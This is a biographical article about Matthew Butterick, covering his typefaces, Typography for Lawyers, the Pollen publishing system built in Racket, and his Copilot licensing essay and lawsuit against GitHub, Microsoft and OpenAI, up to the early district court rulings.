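# Matthew Butterick: typographer, programmer and lawyer in the AI copyright suits

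## From type design and web business to Typography for Lawyers

Matthew Butterick, born in 1970, is an American type designer, writer, programmer and lawyer who lives in Los Angeles. Lawyers know him for *Typography for Lawyers*, a guide to laying out legal documents that he began as a website in 2008. He became more widely known in November 2022, when he and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They then sued several makers of image and text generators.

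### Harvard and the Font Bureau

Butterick graduated from Harvard in 1992 with a degree in visual and environmental studies, a visual-arts course, and also studied some mathematics. He got much of his practical training at the Bow & Arrow Press, a small print studio in Adams House, a student residence. According to Bloomberg Law's December 2023 profile, *AI's Billion-Dollar Copyright Battle Starts With a Font Designer*, he learned to set type and print there by methods that go back to the fifteenth century, while also learning digital typesetting on Macintosh computers. Harvard's Houghton Library holds some of his work in its permanent collection.

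He went to work in Boston for the Font Bureau, a company that designs and sells type. Type Network describes his role there as typeface designer and engineer. A typeface is a design for a set of characters, and a font is the software file that puts it on a page or screen, though people often use the words interchangeably. The job title reflects both drawing the letters and making the file work.

His typefaces from those years include Herald Gothic, a narrow face with bevelled corners, and Wessex, a text face that Devroye's *Type Design Information Page* says he modelled on the wide italic of W. A. Dwiggins's Caledonia. Hermes (1995) revives a German sans serif (a face without the small finishing strokes at the ends of letters) that Heinz Hoffmann drew in 1908 and that several foundries sold, some as Hermes and one as Block. Factory printers used such faces for everyday work, which wore down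 the metal type. Anyone reviving the design therefore has to choose between the crisp letter that the foundry made and the battered one that readers saw on paper. Butterick gave Hermes blunt corners, which suggest the wear of rough presswork, according to a description reproduced by Fonts In Use.

He came back to the design twice. In 2010, after about 15 years without drawing type, he added weights, italics and alternate characters. In 2018 he moved the family to his own label, MB Type, as Hermes Maia. He replaced the single-storey *a* (a bowl and a stem, as in handwriting) with the double-storey form usual in print, made the ampersand more conventional and redrew the figures 1 to 5. The older *a* and ampersand survive as alternates. Because an *a* appears in nearly every line of English, changing it changes the look of the whole page. The set of font files has grown too, and Practical Typography's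 *Hermes Maia* page lists 144 of them in six weights, including versions with tabular figures, which share one width so that columns of numbers line up.

### Atomic Vision, Red Hat and open-source licences

Butterick left type design after someone showed him a web browser. He moved to San Francisco and founded Atomic Vision, a studio that designed websites for businesses. It grew to more than 25 employees, and its clients included the reproductive-health organisation Planned Parenthood and the technology publisher CNET. He pushed for simple, functional sites made mostly of text. In a 2010 interview for AIGA, the American association of designers, he told the design writer Steven Heller that nobody wanted such sites in 1995 but everybody did by about 2003.

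The studio became part of Red Hat, then the leading American seller of packaged versions of Linux, the free operating system. Leonard (1999), in *Red Hat snags Atomic designers*, reported that a spokesman denied any acquisition of the studio but confirmed that Butterick and many of his staff were now Red Hat employees. Neither side would explain further, because Red Hat had filed to go public and securities rules barred it from promoting its stock. Red Hat has since listed the deal as its first acquisition, describing it as a purchase of "certain assets of Atomic Vision" to improve its website. Both statements can be true if Red Hat bought assets and hired people without buying the firm. Butterick stayed at Red Hat for two years.

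Those years put him on the open-source side of a dispute about copying code. Red Hat's business depended on open-source software, whose authors let anyone use, change and share the code. Microsoft, which sold its software under closed terms, campaigned against open source. It argued that programs assembled from other people's code would contain many intellectual-property violations, and Steve Ballmer, its chief executive at the time, used the word "cancer".

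Open-source programmers based their answer on the licences. Copyright covers code as well as prose, so copying someone else's program requires permission. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission in advance, on certain conditions. The MIT licence, which Butterick uses for his own software, has few conditions. Anyone may use, alter or sell the code, even inside a closed commercial product, as long as the author's copyright notice and the licence text stay with every copy or substantial portion of the code.

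The GNU General Public License, or GPL, requires much more. A company that distributes a product containing GPL code may have to release the product under the GPL as well. In *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, sircmpwn uses the familiar term "copyleft surprise" for this risk. Ballmer's metaphor makes more sense as a complaint about this licence than about open source in general, since MIT terms do not spread this way. The difference also limits what code programmers can combine. Butterick cannot put GPL code in one of his MIT projects, because that would offer it to others on looser terms than its author set. In his June 2022 essay *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, he wrote that he cannot pass along "permissions I never had in the first place".

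Attribution matters in this system because an author who gives code away under MIT terms has waived payment and nearly all control, so credit is most of what remains. Without the notice, later programmers also can't tell whose work it is or which terms apply. Butterick argues that open source grew in this period because its authors were fastidious about explicit, enforceable licences. He is partisan, but his argument does answer Microsoft, which had assumed in its objection that nobody was keeping track.

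### Law school and a first practice

After Red Hat, Butterick took time off, moved to Los Angeles, did yoga and played in bands. Friends were going back to start-ups, but he felt burned out on the website business, though not on design. He told Heller that commerce had worn away his enthusiasm for the creative parts. He wanted to keep design as something he did for himself and for friends, so he needed another way to earn a living. He was looking for intellectually rigorous work that he could do alone, that people would pay for, and that used different skills, and law met those requirements. He also saw a similarity that others missed, which was that both design and law involved making complicated things understandable to somebody else.

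He graduated from the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 2007 and joined the California bar the same year. His practice was civil litigation for people "steamrolled by bigger adversaries", as he told Heller. It included artists' cases, some over intellectual property and others over nonpayment. Musicians, painters and illustrators came to him more often than designers did, and in March 2010 he had no designers as clients. One type designer had telephoned the week before to ask how to copyright his typefaces, and Butterick gave him the bad news without charging him. The law-review note *Font Wars* explains that American copyright law protects font software, as computer code, but not the design of the letters, both of which Butterick had spent years making.

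Butterick's first spell as a practising lawyer was short. He says on his current law-firm site that he reactivated his licence after 12 years away. He returned in 2022, so he would have left in about 2010. The recession that followed his graduation had made it a bad time to be a junior lawyer, and by then a side project was taking over.

### The Courier dispute and the book

Butterick traces Typography for Lawyers to his first legal writing paper at UCLA, which he set in Stempel Garamond, a typeface common in book publishing. The professor told him to use Courier next time. Courier imitates a typewriter and is monospaced, so an *i* takes up as much width as an *m*. Butterick told Heller that he asked why and learned only that this was how lawyers did it. Thirteen years later, he told Bloomberg Law that the professor had cited court rules, so he looked up the rules of several courts and found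 no such requirement.

Bloomberg Law calls the requirement a myth, and no such rule applied generally, but the belief had some basis. Butterick's own guide cites a Florida appellate rule that limited lawyers to 14-point Times New Roman or 12-point Courier New. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) compared the federal appeals courts and found that two of them, the First and Fourth Circuits, still issue their own opinions in Courier New.

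Butterick put *Typography for Lawyers* online in 2008, expecting a small following of like-minded nerds and at least one angry letter from a forty-year veteran loyal to Courier. Two years later, no such letter had come, and he had signed a book contract. The book appeared in 2010 with a foreword by Bryan Garner, the author of standard guides to legal usage, and won the Legal Writing Institute's Golden Pen Award in 2012. A version for general readers, *Practical Typography*, followed in 2013. Ruth Anne Robbins, a law professor at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Law she would be shocked to find a legal-writing professor who taught typography without mentioning him.

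In the *Introduction* to *Typography for Lawyers*, Butterick argues that lawyers are publishers because they edit, format, print and file what they write. He notes that in May 2018 about 1.13 million Americans held law-related jobs, compared with some 732,000 in print publishing. If legal documents are professionally published, he reasons, they should meet the standards of professional publishing. For a long time they could not, because law offices had typewriters and publishers had typesetting machines. Word processors and laser printers closed most of that gap, but lawyers kept typing as before, and most of the habits Butterick wants them to drop are left over from the typewriter.

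In *where do the rules come from?*, a page of *Typography for Lawyers*, he explains that his standards come from the customs of professional typographers and the majority view of authorities, filtered through his own experience in typography and law. He does not claim scientific backing for them. He thinks the purpose of typography is to hold the reader's attention, which he calls a writer's most valuable resource in a passage Mitchell (2011) quotes in his review. Judges read because it is their job, and they may skim when tired.

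### Three rules on one motion

*Typography for Lawyers* uses before-and-after pairs, including one for a motion, the document in which a lawyer asks a judge to order something. The "before" page resembles many real motions. It is set in Arial, with underlining throughout and two spaces after each sentence. The text runs almost into the vertical lines at the edges of the page, and the last heading breaks across two pages. The corrected page has the same words, and three of the guide's rules explain much of why it is easier to read.

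The first is never to underline. *Typography for Lawyers* explains that typewriters had no bold or italic, so typists emphasized words by backing up the carriage and typing underscores beneath them. Word processors make this workaround unnecessary. They draw underlines mechanically, whereas a type designer has drawn the bold and italic to match the regular letters. Butterick removes the underlining from the motion. He says the *Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual, permits italics for case names, though some lawyers believe it requires underlining.

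The second matter is capitals, which are fine for less than one line but bad for a paragraph. On the *all caps* page of *Typography for Lawyers*, Butterick gives two reasons. People read lowercase faster because they read far more of it, and lowercase words have varied outlines, with some letters rising and others dropping, while capitals turn every word into a rectangle. The first reason would probably be enough by itself. Lawyers capitalise a paragraph to make sure that people read it, but readers skip it as a result. In the motion, he keeps a short heading in capitals but adds a little space between the letters, and he corrects the subheadings that had a capital on every word.

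Line length is the third, and the page margins determine it. Butterick recommends an average of 45 to 90 characters a line, counting spaces, because readers can lose their place when their eyes travel back from the end of a long line. The *line length* page of *Practical Typography* suggests checking this without software by seeing whether two to three lowercase alphabets fit on a line. California's court rules ask for margins of at least one inch on the left and half an inch on the right. On American letter paper, 8.5 inches wide, a lawyer who uses those minimums gets a seven-inch line, which is too long for most fonts at 12 points, but a lawyer may widen the margins and still comply. A reviewer at Marquette Law School, in *Typography for Lawyers*, had reached a similar view after reading hundreds of briefs as a clerk at the Wisconsin Supreme Court, where the state attorney general's briefs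 stood out for their wide margins and short lines.

Butterick reads court rules this closely throughout *Typography for Lawyers*, both for what they require and for what they leave open. He tells lawyers to read "double-spaced" as exactly twice the type size, so that 12-point type gets lines 24 points apart. Microsoft Word's "Double" setting is about 15 per cent looser, so a lawyer who follows his advice fits more lines on a page. Robins Kaplan's *Line design* cites a judge who rejected a brief for that reason. But the guide's page on *how to interpret court rules* also tells lawyers to respect a judge's unwritten preferences and, where a rule names a font, to use it.

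Butterick answers lawyers who object that judges care only about substance by pointing to how judges format their own opinions. The *court opinions* page of *Typography for Lawyers* shows the Utah Supreme Court abandoning monospaced type, underlining and cramped margins. He reports that every sceptical lawyer he shows the two versions to would rather read the new one. The comparison shows which version people prefer, but Butterick does not claim to know whether a judge who likes the page is more likely to grant the motion.

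### Equity and its use by courts

Readers of the website kept asking Butterick to design a font for lawyers. Butterick, in *TFL Fonts*, recalls thinking that he never would, since lawyers had hardly touched the good fonts already on sale. What changed his mind was a practical complaint. Many courts limit briefs by the page, and lawyers told him they disliked Times New Roman but could not give it up, because nothing else fitted so many words on a sheet. They were right about that, he told Helmond, in *IndyBar Interrogatories*: Times New Roman began as a newspaper face, so it is narrower than most book faces. (His own remedy would be for courts to limit words instead of pages.)

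He released Equity in 2011 to address that constraint. It updates Ehrhardt, a text face of the 1930s, and he drew it to take up no more room than Times New Roman while reading better. Slaw's *A Typeface Designed for Lawyers* (2011) quotes his remark, from an earlier article, that he wanted it to resemble "a navy-blue Armani suit". The original release had 24 fonts, including separate capitals with the spacing already adjusted, so that a lawyer could follow the guide's advice on headings without extra effort.

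In the summer of 2020, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, became the first federal circuit to make Equity the official font of its opinions and orders. Judge Don Willett, a Texan who led the redesign, compared Equity to a Rolls-Royce and then, as higher praise, to a Ford pickup truck with all the extras. He said a court's job was "not just to present clear opinions, but to present our opinions clearly". Butterick quoted him with delight in *Choose wisely (2020 edition)*. Four years later, an article from the circuit's bar association recommended Equity to lawyers who appear before the court (BAFFC, 2024).

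Bloomberg Law describes Equity as widely used by courts, government agencies and law firms, but few courts are confirmed users. Butterick's site names two that publish opinions in it, the Fifth Circuit and the Court of Appeals of Georgia. In a May 2026 comparison, Gruber found that six federal circuits still used Times New Roman and that the Second and Seventh used Palatino. Butterick says thousands of individual lawyers have bought Equity, but most federal appellate courts still use fonts that came with their computers.

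The Seventh Circuit gave him a different sort of endorsement in June 2024, in a case about a virtual-reality ride in a shopping mall. The ride's operator had stopped paying rent and lost the lease, and its former owner later sued the mall's manager. Judge Easterbrook (2024), in *AsymaDesign, LLC v. CBL & Associates Management, Inc.*, dismissed the appeal, then turned to the brief's typeface. The company's lawyer, Jason Epstein, had set the brief in Bernhard Modern, a display face suited to film posters and familiar from the titles of *The Twilight Zone*. Its lowercase letters are very small beside its capitals, which looks elegant in a title but makes long passages tiring to read. To show this, the court printed two paragraphs of its own opinion in Bernhard Modern at 16 points, and added one sentence at 12 points that it said needed a magnifying glass.

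One of those paragraphs recommends *Typography for Lawyers*. "If you don't believe our Handbook, believe Butterick", Easterbrook wrote, referring to the circuit's own guide for lawyers, which has several pages on type. Butterick's site omits the clause about the Handbook, which makes the endorsement sound a little grander, since the court was offering him as a second authority after itself. In a 2010 exchange with Heller, Butterick had praised the Seventh Circuit's typography guide. Epstein was less impressed and told Wood (2024), in *7th Circ. Lambasts Lawyer's 'Twilight Zone' Font*, that he was unlikely to change.

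The court dismissed the appeal because only the company's owner, who was not a lawyer, had signed the notice of appeal. The typeface was not the reason. When Heller asked Butterick whether a typeface could decide a case, he said no, and that people should be glad of it, because a federal prisoner with no lawyer can send in a complaint in pencil and the court still has to take it seriously. He called typography "an optimization of a lawyer's work, not the core". With his own briefs, 33 of which were beside him waiting to go to court that day, he checked the argument first and the type last.

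## Practical Typography, Pollen and the Racket language

Butterick published *Practical Typography* as a website in July 2013. Its predecessor, *Typography for Lawyers*, had gone from website to paperback. An agent brought him a good offer for the new book from a well-known publisher, but he turned it down when she couldn't tell him whether he could design it himself. In *The economics of a web-based book, year two* (2015), he explains that a book about typography has to show its subject as well as describe it.

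### A book on the honour system

Anyone could read all of *Practical Typography* without paying, and it had no advertising, but Butterick refused to call it free. He asked readers who found it useful to send him a few dollars or to buy something else he had made, usually a font. In Alphabettes' *Impractical Thoughts on Paying for Practical Typography*, a reader who admired the book complained that the payment options left her "indecisive and guilt-ridden".

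He published accounts for each of the first three years. The last set came out in August 2016, in Practical Typography's *To pay or not to pay*.

| | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers (approximate) | 650,000 | 700,000 | 615,000 |
| Direct payments | 321 | 244 | 489 |
| Income from direct payments | $3,676 | $3,030 | $5,472 |
| Font sales due to the book (estimated) | 450 | 325 | 310 |
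| Income credited at $25 a sale | $11,250 | $8,125 | $7,750 |
| Total | $14,926 | $11,155 | $13,222 |

Fonts account for about 69 per cent of the three-year total of $39,303, even though Butterick counted only a notional referral fee of $25 for each sale. His font packages cost between $59 and $299. If his estimate of 450 sales in the first year is right, they brought in at least $26,550, so the book was worth more to him than he recorded in its accounts.

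Butterick was puzzled that more people would buy a font licence than send a much smaller sum for the book, and he invited economists to explain it. _dps (2014) posted the first report to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, as *The economics of a web-based book*, and several readers tried to answer. One pointed out that font buyers get something new, while donors pay for a book they have already read. An employee can also charge a font to the company, but would have trouble justifying a gift to an author. The same reader called the whole book an excellent sales pitch for the fonts, though another had found the pitch tiresome.

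Nathan Barry, who sold his own books online and ran an email-marketing company, told Butterick in that discussion that he could make $100,000 a year by setting a price, collecting email addresses and sending automated sales pitches between free lessons. Barry had an interest in recommending email, but each of his three books had earned roughly that much in its first year from a similar amount of traffic. A post at Boing Boing (2015) made fun of the idea that "have a price" was a manipulative technique.

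Butterick thought that pestering readers would spoil the calm he wanted the book to have. He also calculated that if a month's work raised direct payments by a quarter, it would bring in about $750 a year, which was poor pay for the time. That is a fair argument against making small improvements, but Barry was proposing a different way of selling the book, which Butterick never tried.

In the second year he had more readers but earned less. He concluded that traffic was a poor guide to income, because most of the new visitors came from sites such as Reddit, BuzzFeed and Hacker News, looked at one page and left. In his view, authors can control only what they make and the terms on which they offer it. He considered blocking those sites but decided that openness was worth the drawbacks. In the third year, he instead sent visitors from 15 to 20 high-traffic sites to a page headed *Help keep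 this book alive*, which said that one self-employed typographer had spent years on the book and needed some of them to pay.

Direct payments doubled, and income from them rose by 81 per cent. (Butterick reported 48 per cent, which is roughly the rise since year one.) He credited the new page, which is plausible because readership fell over the same period, but he did not report how many of the payments came from people who had seen the page.

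He judged the experiment a success compared with print. He estimated that a typical non-fiction book sells 1,000 to 3,000 copies in its lifetime and pays its author $2 or $3 a copy, so $5,000 to $8,000 would be an optimistic total. An author with no fonts to sell would have received only the direct payments, but those still came to $12,178 over three years. Butterick had written the publishing software himself, and he conceded that a less technical writer would find the difficulties of web publishing insurmountable.

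### Why he wrote his own software

Readers of *Typography for Lawyers* had begged for a Kindle edition, so Butterick made one. He thought it was awful and dropped it when the second edition came out. He saw no sense in arguing for good typography in a format that ruined it. PDF gave him control over the page, but he considered it a simulation of paper that needlessly limited a book people would read on a screen.

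That left the web, where browsers had recently begun to support downloadable fonts. He had built the *Typography for Lawyers* site in WordPress, a popular system for running websites, which made basic publishing easy but complex layouts hard. In Practical Typography's *How this book was made*, he describes wanting a short notation for complicated layouts, with commands inside ordinary text. He designed one and wrote a prototype in the programming language Python, but it barely worked. While looking for help, he found Racket, a language in the Lisp family, and its documentation tool Scribble, whose developers had already solved the hardest of his problems. He rewrote everything in Racket and called the result Pollen.

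He had also looked at existing formats for marking up text. Markdown, in which a writer types asterisks around a word to emphasise it, is easy to read, but it covers only part of HTML, the language of web pages, and writers cannot add to it. XML lets writers invent their own labels, but Butterick found that its many angle brackets made it hard to write in. Pollen lets writers invent labels with a lighter notation, and those labels can also run code.

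### From a source line to a web page

Pollen's front page gives the idea behind it as "The book is a program". In practice, an author types ordinary text and puts a lozenge, ◊, in front of anything that Pollen should treat as a command. Pollen's *Fourth tutorial* uses a very short job application, which contains this line:

```
I ◊emph{really} want this job.
```

The command is `emph`, and the braces enclose the text it applies to. Pollen first turns the line into a nested list, which Racket programmers call an X-expression:

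```
(root "I " (emph "really") " want this job.")
```

Each pair of parentheses holds one list, which begins with a label, or tag, followed by the tag's contents. Here `root` stands for the whole document, and the smaller list inside it holds the emphasised word. The lists mark where the emphasis begins and ends, but they don't yet specify what it should look like.

The author settles that with a function, a piece of code that takes some input and returns a result. Every tag in Pollen calls the function of the same name, and whatever the function returns replaces the tag and its contents. If the author has not written such a function, Pollen keeps the tag as it is. The tutorial defines one for `emph` in a file called `pollen.rkt`:

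```
(define (emph . elements)
  (txexpr 'strong empty elements))
```

The first line names the function and collects everything between the braces under the name `elements`. The second builds a new list with the same contents and the tag `strong`, which is HTML's tag for important text. (The word `empty` means that the tag has no extra attributes, such as a colour.) The document becomes:

```
(root "I " (strong "really") " want this job.")
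```

Pollen works from the innermost tag outwards, so it calls the function for `root` last, when everything else is finished. An author can use that function to tidy the whole page. Pollen's *Third tutorial* has it turn blank lines into paragraph breaks, straight quotation marks into curly ones and triple hyphens into dashes. A template, which supplies the parts that all pages share, then converts the list to HTML:

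```
I <strong>really</strong> want this job.
```

Browsers normally show this with "really" in bold. Suppose the author decides, 300 pages later, that emphasis should be italic. The only change needed is one word in the function, from `strong` to `em`:

```
(define (emph . elements)
  (txexpr 'em empty elements))
```

The same source line now produces:

```
I <em>really</em> want this job.
```

Every source file in the project automatically imports `pollen.rkt`, so when the author renders the book again, every use of `◊emph` turns italic without any edits to the text.

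A search-and-replace cannot do the same job, because italics in books also mark film titles and terms that appear for the first time, and a search cannot distinguish these uses. An author who tags film titles as `movie-title` can restyle them separately, or have the program compile a list of every film in the book.

Functions can also check which format Pollen is producing. For plain text, the tutorial's `emph` puts two asterisks on each side of the word, and its `heading` function uses capitals, since plain text has no bold. For LaTeX, a typesetting system that scientists use, the functions return LaTeX commands. Pollen can pass that version to a separate program to make a PDF. All these documents come from one source file, so a writer has to correct the text only once.

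This freedom has drawbacks. Because tags are functions, their names can clash with those already defined in Racket. The third tutorial shows an author tagging the Panama Canal's 77 kilometres as `length` and getting an error, because Racket has a `length` function that counts the items in a list. Invented tags can also end up in the finished page. One reader on Hacker News complained that *Practical Typography* used a `topic` tag instead of a standard HTML heading tag.

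The larger drawback is that authors have to program. *How I wrote 'Why Cryptocurrencies?'* (2020) describes another online book made with Pollen. Its author liked the markup and would choose Pollen again, despite having to write code for "a bunch of things". Butterick says Pollen made up for his own investment within five years. But he had several books to publish with it, and someone with a single simple book might do better with WordPress.

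### Racket and *Beautiful Racket*

Racket suited this work because it is a Lisp, one of a family of languages dating to 1958 that write both code and data as nested lists. A Racket function can therefore process a web page in the form of an X-expression as it would any other list. Many other languages treat HTML either as a string of characters, which hides its structure, or as a tree of objects, which Butterick finds unwieldy. The other half of Pollen's design came from Scribble, in which a document is text with code embedded in it, the reverse of the arrangement in most languages.

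Butterick was not a trained computer scientist. In *Why Racket?*, part of Beautiful Racket, he says he needed 100 to 200 hours with the language to see its benefits, and criticises Lisp enthusiasts for promising enlightenment without explaining what it is. He also acknowledges that few people use Racket, counting 11,725 Racket projects on GitHub against nearly 7.5 million in JavaScript. A Racket programmer may therefore run into a problem nobody has seen before, and an employer would have few people to hire.

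Racket's support for making new languages excited him most, and his online book *Beautiful Racket* teaches programmers how to make them. A new language in Racket needs two main parts, a reader and an expander. The reader turns what the user types into Racket's nested lists, and the expander determines what those lists mean. If a language allowed the line `add 2 and 3`, for example, its reader might produce `(add 2 3)`, and its expander would make `add` perform addition. Racket then runs the resulting program, so someone making a small language does not have to build a system for running programs.

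*Beautiful Racket*, Butterick's introduction to language-oriented programming, begins with a language that readers make in an hour, according to Class Central's chapter list. Later projects include `jsonic`, which extends a data format, and a version of BASIC, which takes three chapters. Matthew Flatt, one of Racket's core developers, wrote the foreword. Butterick had said in his third-year accounts that *Practical Typography* persuaded him to publish another book in a similar way, and he also asks readers of *Beautiful Racket* to pay.

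He did a lot of unpaid work for Racket itself, designing the typography and layout of its documentation and spending about five weeks preparing one day of teaching for its 2018 summer school. In *The redesigned Racket blog*, Butterick (2016) recalls that he wanted to abolish the project's blog until a colleague persuaded him to redesign it.

Butterick wrote in *Why I no longer contribute to Racket* (Beautiful Racket, June 2021) that he had stopped contributing in January 2020 because Matthias Felleisen, a founder of the project, had bullied him over several years, including at a staff meeting during the 2018 school. Felleisen publicly apologised for becoming "emotional and overly intense" at that meeting. In *An Apology*, McCarthy, Clements and colleagues (2021) wrote on behalf of the rest of the core team that they were sorry and should have intervened. Butterick kept using Racket and maintaining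 his book about it.

### Quad, Archetype and the public code

Pollen relies on other software to lay out printed pages, using LaTeX, for example, to produce PDFs. Butterick began Quad, a document-layout system, to handle PDF and print typesetting. He also made Archetype, a font editor. On his website, he describes his focus as "computational typesetting", meaning software that makes typographic decisions automatically.

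He published much of this work as open source. The software notice for *Beautiful Racket* is the MIT licence, which requires little more than credit. Pollen may have started on stricter terms, because an old directory entry, Jamstack's *Pollen*, lists it under the LGPL, which requires people who distribute a modified version of a library to share their changes.

By 2021 Butterick had been involved in open-source projects for nearly 25 years, and he accepted that once code is under an open licence, "the inventor doesn't control the outcome". He kept Pollen in a public GitHub repository under the account name mbutterick. GitHub later used public code to train Copilot, and Pollen was among the code available to it.

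## The Copilot essay and the suit against GitHub

GitHub released Copilot to all programmers in June 2022. A user types part of a program, such as the name of a function, and Copilot suggests code to complete it by predicting the most likely continuation, based on patterns in billions of lines of public code. Butterick tried it that week and published *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, in which he called it an engine for violating open-source licences. He wrote that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had finally built the "black hole of IP rights" it once accused open source of being.

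### A test with prime numbers

Butterick asked Copilot for a function to calculate the *n*th prime number (the fifth is 11). Copilot wrote one that starts a list with 2, then adds each odd number from 3 upwards that passes a check called `isPrime`. But `isPrime` did not exist, so the program could not run. He typed its first line, and Copilot filled in the rest.

The new function checks whether any whole number from 2 to *n* − 1 divides *n* exactly. It returns "false" if one does and "true" if none does.

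| *n* | Divisors tried | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2, 3 | false | yes |
| 7 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | true | yes |
| 2 | none | true | yes |
| 1 | none | true | no |

The function has no divisors to try for 1 or 2, so it returns "true" for both, although 1 is not a prime. The error doesn't affect the program Butterick asked for, which starts checking at 3, but it could affect anyone who reused `isPrime` elsewhere. Butterick did not discuss the error, saying only that the code "maybe" worked and that he would expect as much from a talented 12-year-old who had just learned about primes.

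Butterick was less impressed by an example from Copilot's marketing, a test for a prime-checking function in Java. The test checks only the ten primes from 2 to 29, so a function that classified every number as prime would pass.

Thousands of programmers could have written code this ordinary, so the experiment is evidence about Copilot's quality in 2022 but provides little evidence about copying, for which Butterick had a separate argument.

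### Licences that users cannot see

Suppose Copilot suggests thirty lines that closely match somebody's published function. What the user then owes the author depends on the licence, and the GPL asks far more than the MIT licence. But Copilot shows neither the author nor the licence, so the user cannot tell which terms apply, or whether any do. Microsoft advised users to test generated code and scan it for intellectual-property problems, as they would with any code they had not written themselves. Butterick objected that this put the whole burden on users while withholding the information they needed to carry it. He concluded that companies should keep Copilot off their programmers' machines, and expected that they soon would. (By 2026 he had conceded that they had not.)

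Some people told Butterick he was using Copilot wrongly, since it was meant to finish single lines. He agreed that single lines probably posed no licence problem worth worrying about. But all 14 examples on Copilot's web page showed it writing whole blocks of code.

Butterick's remedy was a chain of custody, the record that lawyers keep of where a piece of evidence has been so that a court can trust it. Copilot would keep licence information attached to each piece of code as it passed through the model. A user could then see where a suggestion came from, or ask for an *n*th-prime function made only from MIT-licensed code. This would be difficult because training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings a little for each example, and every suggestion depends on all of them, so the model has no labelled pieces of training code to trace. Butterick expected this objection and replied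 that the limits of current systems might not last. A more modest version would compare each suggestion with the training code and list the close matches, which would catch verbatim copying but miss a loose rewrite.

Other programmers wanted new open-source licences that banned AI training. Butterick opposed the idea because open source had never restricted what people could use code for, and because a ban would also shut out later systems that behaved better. A ban might not work anyway, because developers need no licence if training on public code is fair use. This US doctrine permits some copying without the owner's consent, and courts apply it case by case, considering the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Butterick thought it far from settled whether AI training qualified. He argued that even if the training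 was lawful, the output might not be, and that Microsoft would never promise otherwise because nobody can guarantee what such a system will produce.

### Leaving GitHub

Six days after the essay appeared, Butterick reported that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, was urging authors to give up GitHub. He agreed, and was already moving his own code. In June 2018, when Microsoft announced it was buying GitHub, he had predicted that the site would eventually stop supporting open source and had said that its users should leave.

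Finding a replacement for GitHub took him about a month. He first paid for a Sourcehut account, but Sourcehut did not work with the Racket package server, which Pollen relied on. He then tried Codeberg. It ran on a free program called Gitea, so he decided to set up his own Gitea server. He used Gitea's migration tool to transfer his projects, with their bug reports and history of proposed changes. In early 2025, tired of maintaining the server, he moved to GitLab. He had decided against GitLab in 2022 because it seemed to be "slouching toward AI", and he still did not love it. Moving his projects did not let him withdraw code that GitHub had already used for training.

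### The partnership with Joseph Saveri

In the June essay Butterick said he was not worried about Copilot's effect on open source, since he assumed careful companies would refuse to use it. By October he was describing it as a threat to open-source communities. On the website he set up for an investigation of Copilot, he argued that people who use a project's code normally visit its pages, report bugs and sometimes stay to help. If Copilot gives them the code without the project's name, they have no reason to visit, and the project loses the people who would have kept it going. This complaint depends on Copilot being popular and, unlike the one about licences, would hold even if every suggestion were legal.

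Butterick later cited an economic study, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, in support. "Vibe coding" means having an AI write software from a description. The study concludes that open source cannot survive widespread AI use where developers earn money entirely from direct contact with users. Much open-source work is unpaid, and the developers who do it would lose help and attention instead.

Joseph Saveri, a class-action lawyer in San Francisco, had been reading Butterick on typography since about 2012 and contacted him about Copilot. Butterick reactivated his California law licence in 2022, though accounts differ on the month. On 17 October he announced that he and Saveri's firm were investigating a possible lawsuit and asked programmers to help.

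### The complaint

They filed the suit on 3 November 2022 in the federal court in San Francisco, against GitHub, Microsoft and a group of OpenAI companies. OpenAI had made Codex, the model behind Copilot. Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan (2024) recount in *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* that the plaintiffs, two anonymous programmers named as J. Doe 1 and J. Doe 2, said the defendants had trained both products on their code. A second suit a week later added two more plaintiffs. Butterick (2022) said in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* that the proposed class might include millions of GitHub users, and that as far as he knew this was the first American class action over the training and output of AI systems.

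The case concerned code under eleven popular licences, among them the MIT licence, the GPL and the Apache licence, all of which require credit to the author. The plaintiffs claimed that the defendants had broken these licences, which they treated as contracts. They also relied on section 1202(b) of title 17 of the US Code, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It protects copyright management information (CMI), meaning the author names, copyright notices and licence terms attached to a work. The section forbids three things:

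1. intentionally removing or altering CMI without permission;
2. distributing CMI that one knows somebody has altered or removed without permission;
3. distributing works or copies of works, knowing that somebody has removed or altered their CMI without permission.

A plaintiff must also show that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that this would encourage or hide copyright infringement.

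The programmers did not claim copyright infringement. Poritz notes in *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* that this was unusual among suits against AI companies. An infringement claim would have been harder for them to bring. The owner of an American work generally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few people register code that they give away. The defendants could also have raised fair use immediately. By suing over missing notices and broken licences, the programmers could try to win without first settling whether training on their code was lawful. Section 1202 also allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation without proof of financial loss, which programmers who charge nothing would struggle to provide.

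Bersh (2026) argues in a *Stanford Law Review* note that Congress never meant section 1202 to decide whether generative AI infringes copyright, and that courts should read it narrowly so that they have to answer that question directly.

Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy also disliked Copilot, but he had doubts about the suit's aims. The Conservancy enforces the GPL under principles that put compliance with the licence ahead of money, and Kuhn wanted the lawyers to adopt them. A class action can end with payments to programmers and their lawyers without changing the product. When Butterick filed the case, he said he wanted to hold AI companies accountable and make AI "fair & ethical for everyone", but that did not commit the lawyers to any particular settlement terms.

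### Two rounds in the district court

Judge Jon Tigar first ruled on the complaint in May 2023. He dismissed most of the claims, including fraud and interference with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. The central claims, over broken licences and missing copyright management information, survived. Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* therefore fairly describes the same decision as a refusal to throw out the bulk of the case.

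Tigar also accepted at that stage that the defendants might have left out the notices on purpose. The plaintiffs relied on GitHub's explanation that it had changed Copilot, after which the tool stopped reproducing some kinds of notice. Tigar found that this supported a "reasonable inference" of intent. The Italian lawyer Gallus quotes the passage in *Github Copilot Litigation*.

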